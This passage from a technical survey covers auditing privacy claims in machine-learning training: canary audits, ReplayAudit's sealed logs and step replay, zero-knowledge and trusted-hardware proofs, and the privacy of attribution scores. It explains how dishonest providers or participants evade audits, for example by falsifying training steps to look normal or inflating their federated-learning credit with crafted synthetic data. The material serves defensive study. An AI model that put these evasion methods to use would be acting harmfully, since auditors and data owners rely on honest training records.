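If the auditor can see every step, a canary's score is the dot product of the update and the canary's gradient, summed over all steps. Apart from clipping and noise, this equals the total first-order credit of all the training examples when the canary is the query. A program that computes credits therefore already performs most of the computation needed for this kind of audit.

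Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, each with a gradient that was zero for all parameters except one:

| Claimed ε | Lower limit from the audit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

Much of the gap between the columns comes from the method. The proof has to cover algorithms that occasionally fail for many canaries at once, although Gaussian noise doesn't behave this way. In an idealised calculation with Gaussian noise and 100,000 canaries, the true ε was 4.38, but the best lower limit was about 2.7. The limits are much looser still if the auditor sees only the final model, and adding ordinary training data loosens them further.

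Researchers have since tried to narrow the gap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the roughly Gaussian distribution of the scores instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries' pixels using derivatives taken through the training run, much like those in MAGIC. In tests reported in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), optimised canaries gave clearly higher limits than random ones at ε = 10. At ε = 1, every kind of canary gave a limit close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs.

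#### Why an audit can't prove a claim

A low limit may mean that the training is private or that the attack was weak. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that better attacks on the finished model can't settle which. For any differentially private algorithm, a dishonest developer could build a second one that reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key. If secure digital signatures exist, no practical test that only queries the finished model can distinguish the two algorithms.

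Canary audits are also poorly suited to a ledger with a separate total for each example. Auditors design canaries to have as much effect as possible, so the audits test the worst-case ε. To test a claim that one ordinary image has an ε of 0.5, an auditor would have to train many times with and without that image, because a single run allows only one guess about it. Even this retraining would not test the totals of Yu and colleagues, because those describe one recorded run. An auditor can check them only by recalculating the gradient lengths from that run.

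### Checking that the recorded training took place

In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves versions of the model during training and a verifier repeats selected stretches, prioritizing those with the largest parameter changes. Repeated GPU calculations can differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept small differences. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out that a cheating developer can exploit this by making many small changes that add up. They cite a 2023 security analysis by Fang and colleagues, whose title calls proof-of-learning "more broken than you think".

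#### Proofs of private training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a system that applies these proofs to DP-SGD. The model's owner proves that training gave the promised privacy guarantee, and the auditor learns nothing about the data or the model. Such a proof supports the upper limit on ε, which a canary audit does not.

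These proofs require a lot of computation. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) notes that the proof for a DP-SGD run is also large, so the owner and the auditor have to exchange a great deal of data. In 2023, *zkDL* took less than a second per step to prove ordinary training of a network with 10 million parameters. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a newer system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, which takes 122 to 249 seconds per step. At that rate, proving the 369-step career-advice run from the previous section would take 12 to 26 hours.

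*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes a private training method for convex problems. Verifying its privacy guarantee takes less computation than the fastest known training algorithm. The verifier computes only one gradient per training example. The result does not cover neural networks because training them is not a convex problem.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses trusted hardware instead. A protected area of an ordinary processor monitors DP-SGD while it runs on GPUs that the auditor does not trust. It then produces evidence that the run followed the rules. The monitoring adds modest overhead, but the auditor has to trust the protected hardware.

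#### Sealing a record and replaying parts of it

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It relies on hashes, the short codes mentioned in the previous section. Changing a file changes its hash, so a developer who has handed over the hash can't secretly alter the file later. The audit goes as follows:

1. Before training, the client and the provider fix the starting model, the data and the settings.
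2. At each step, the provider hashes a record of the parameters before and after the step, the batch, the loss, the size of the update and the learning rate. Each record includes the hash of the one before.
3. Every few steps, the provider saves a full checkpoint, including Adam's running averages and the state of the random number generator.
4. After the last step, the provider seals the whole record with a final set of hashes.
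5. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the record.

ReplayAudit avoids the weakness of proof-of-learning by requiring an exact match. The provider and the auditor both use GPU programs that give identical results every time. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

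#### The chance of catching a false step

If the provider falsified k of N steps and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. For a 90% chance of picking a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

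The auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step, which can raise the chance of detection. With a checkpoint every five steps, 10 random checks would have a 55% chance of covering at least one of five skipped updates.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by spending most of the checks on steps with unusual changes in loss or unusual update sizes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and falsified five of them, either by using four times the agreed learning rate or by skipping the update. They did this with three seeds, then calculated the chance that 10 checks would include a false step:

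| Choice of steps | Learning rate too high | Update skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23% | 23% |
| Mostly unusual steps | 64% with every seed | 5%, 30% and 5% |

The most unusual 15% of the steps included 9 of the 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. A provider can also report false values that make a step look normal. The auditor would notice the false values when repeating that step, but would be less likely to choose it.

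In a complete test on a 100-step run, the provider reported a false loss at one step and a false update size at another, and skipped the update at a third. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed the false update size, which the provider had reported as zero. Separate checks of the other two false steps exposed them too. The random audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363 seconds.

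#### What the audit costs

Xia and colleagues also measured how long an audit takes if it must have at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 steps:

| Falsified steps | Random checks | Checks of mostly unusual steps | Change in audit time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 with the wrong learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with the wrong learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
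| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

They chose these numbers of checks knowing which steps were false. A real auditor wouldn't know how many steps the provider had falsified or how unusual those steps looked, so these savings don't predict what an auditor would save in practice.

Recording made training of the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown for long texts. Most of the slowdown came from the exact arithmetic the provider had to use. Hashing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of it.

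ReplayAudit does not record credits. A developer could add them to the sealed records, and the auditor could then recompute every credit in the steps they repeat. But if only one entry were false, an auditor who repeated just 1% of the steps would have little chance of finding it.

The developer must also be able to trust the auditor with the data, because the method reveals the batches and checkpoints. In private training, the auditor could even use the saved state of the random number generator to subtract the noise. A zero-knowledge proof avoids these disclosures but currently requires far more computation per step.

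Replaying also can't show that the data was harmless. If the agreed dataset contains poisoned examples and the provider trains on it correctly, the run passes the audit.

#### Unaltered records can be wrong

Some ledgers protect the record without checking the calculation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger for pricing training data. It stores a hash of the model's weights and a single hash for the dataset, made by combining the hashes of all the documents pair by pair in a Merkle tree. Each entry is linked to the one before, so later changes are easy to detect.

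Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that nobody has altered the record, not that the training or valuation was correct. A seller could enter an invented score in the ledger and leave it unaltered. Honest scores can also be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' very small tests, influence scores had a negative rank correlation with the measured usefulness of the data in several subject areas.

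### Participants who raise their own scores

Correctly calculated scores can still be misleading if participants choose their data to influence the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model. Each trains on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates and scores each participant's contribution.

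In tests, one of ten participants added a small amount of synthetic data designed to raise its score. This moved it from last place to between second and seventh on all nine combinations of dataset and model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its share of the total credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, which put it in second place, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 77%. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little.

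The model's accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, so a drop in accuracy would not reliably reveal the manipulation. In one case accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, so the participant may have deserved some of the extra credit. A common defence that discards unusual updates caught the participant in at most 2% of rounds, while picking someone at random would have caught it in 10%.

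Replaying the training might not expose this manipulation either, because the participant really does train on the synthetic data. Gao and colleagues cite earlier attacks that inflate the scores of individual examples in ordinary training, so the problem isn't limited to federated learning.

### Who may see the scores

Fu and colleagues argue that the aims of attribution and privacy conflict. An attribution score is useful because it shows how much the model depends on one record, and differential privacy limits that dependence.

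The usual way to publish a number privately is to add noise in proportion to the most that one record can change it. For credits, this maximum grows with every step that uses the record. If clipping limits all gradients, including the query's, to length 1, one example's first-order credit at a single step can be as large as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, its total over 100 steps can reach 10.

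Most examples will have far less credit than this maximum. If an example's gradient has length 0.1 and points only slightly towards the query's (a cosine of 0.1), its total credit is 0.1. Publishing that credit with noise of standard deviation 10 would give an ε of 4.4, but the noise would be 100 times as large as the credit.

Stricter clipping reduces the noise but creates ties among the highest scores. Fu and colleagues calculated the influence of 100 training images on a small network for handwritten digits. Most scores were close to zero, but a few were up to about a million times larger. A limit high enough to distinguish those few would require noise that scrambles the ranking of all the others. Even with strict clipping, the estimated effect of one record on a score was larger than the average score.

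Shapley values from repeated retraining have the same problem. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small dataset of digits. With a standard method of estimating Shapley values, the largest change in any example's value was 4.6 times the average value. With other methods, the ratio ranged from 1 to more than 100.

Fu and colleagues add that the privacy loss builds up with every score published, which would make a list for a whole dataset impractical. The loss doesn't have to build up this way for first-order credits from a DP-SGD run in which every example takes part in every step. Once the sequence of models is protected, each record directly affects only its own credit, so a longer list does not need more noise per credit, although even a single credit needs too much noise.

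#### Showing a score only to the record's owner

People can see the first-order credits of their own records from a DP-SGD run without exposing anyone else's data. Influence functions and SOURCE can give more accurate scores because they account for later training, but Fu and colleagues point out that these scores can't be disclosed in the same way. Both methods use the Hessian of the training loss, which depends on everyone's records and which DP-SGD does not protect.

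The query set may need protection too. If a hospital uses its patients' records as the query set, each credit reveals something about those records to the owner of the credited training example.

#### Nearest-neighbour methods

Fu and colleagues identify one type of attribution that fits well with differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by looking at the most similar training examples. The usual version takes a vote among a fixed number of neighbours, and adding one close neighbour can change the result abruptly. A 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, Threshold-kNN Shapley, instead counts all the training examples within a fixed distance. If there are none, it uses the accuracy of a random guess.

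The scores depend on how many examples are nearby and how many of those have the right label. One record can change each count by at most one, so moderate noise is enough to hide it. However, the scores describe the value of data for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they do not show how a training step changed a neural network.

#### Two rules for individual privacy totals

Individual privacy totals are also sensitive, because they depend on each example's gradients. Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to release them, the first of which is to show each person only the total for their own record. They proved that this, like showing people their own first-order credits, does not increase anyone else's privacy loss.

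Under the second rule, the public sees only noisy statistics about all the totals. Yu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1:

| | Average | Lowest tenth below | Median | Highest tenth above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.686 | 0.236 | 0.431 | 1.682 |
| With noise | 0.681 | 0.238 | 0.436 | 1.647 |

The noise can be small because one record hardly affects an average over 60,000. Each record's total is at most 2.4, so one record can change the average by at most 0.00004.

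The same approach might work for the average credit of a large data source. In the example above, a single credit could be as high as 10, but one record among 100,000 can change the average by only 0.0001. A developer who trained with DP-SGD could then publish how much each source contributed, but would have to keep the credits for single examples confidential.

Yu and colleagues also warn that people who learn they have high totals may be more likely to ask for their data to be deleted, and that deletions can weaken the privacy of the people who remain.
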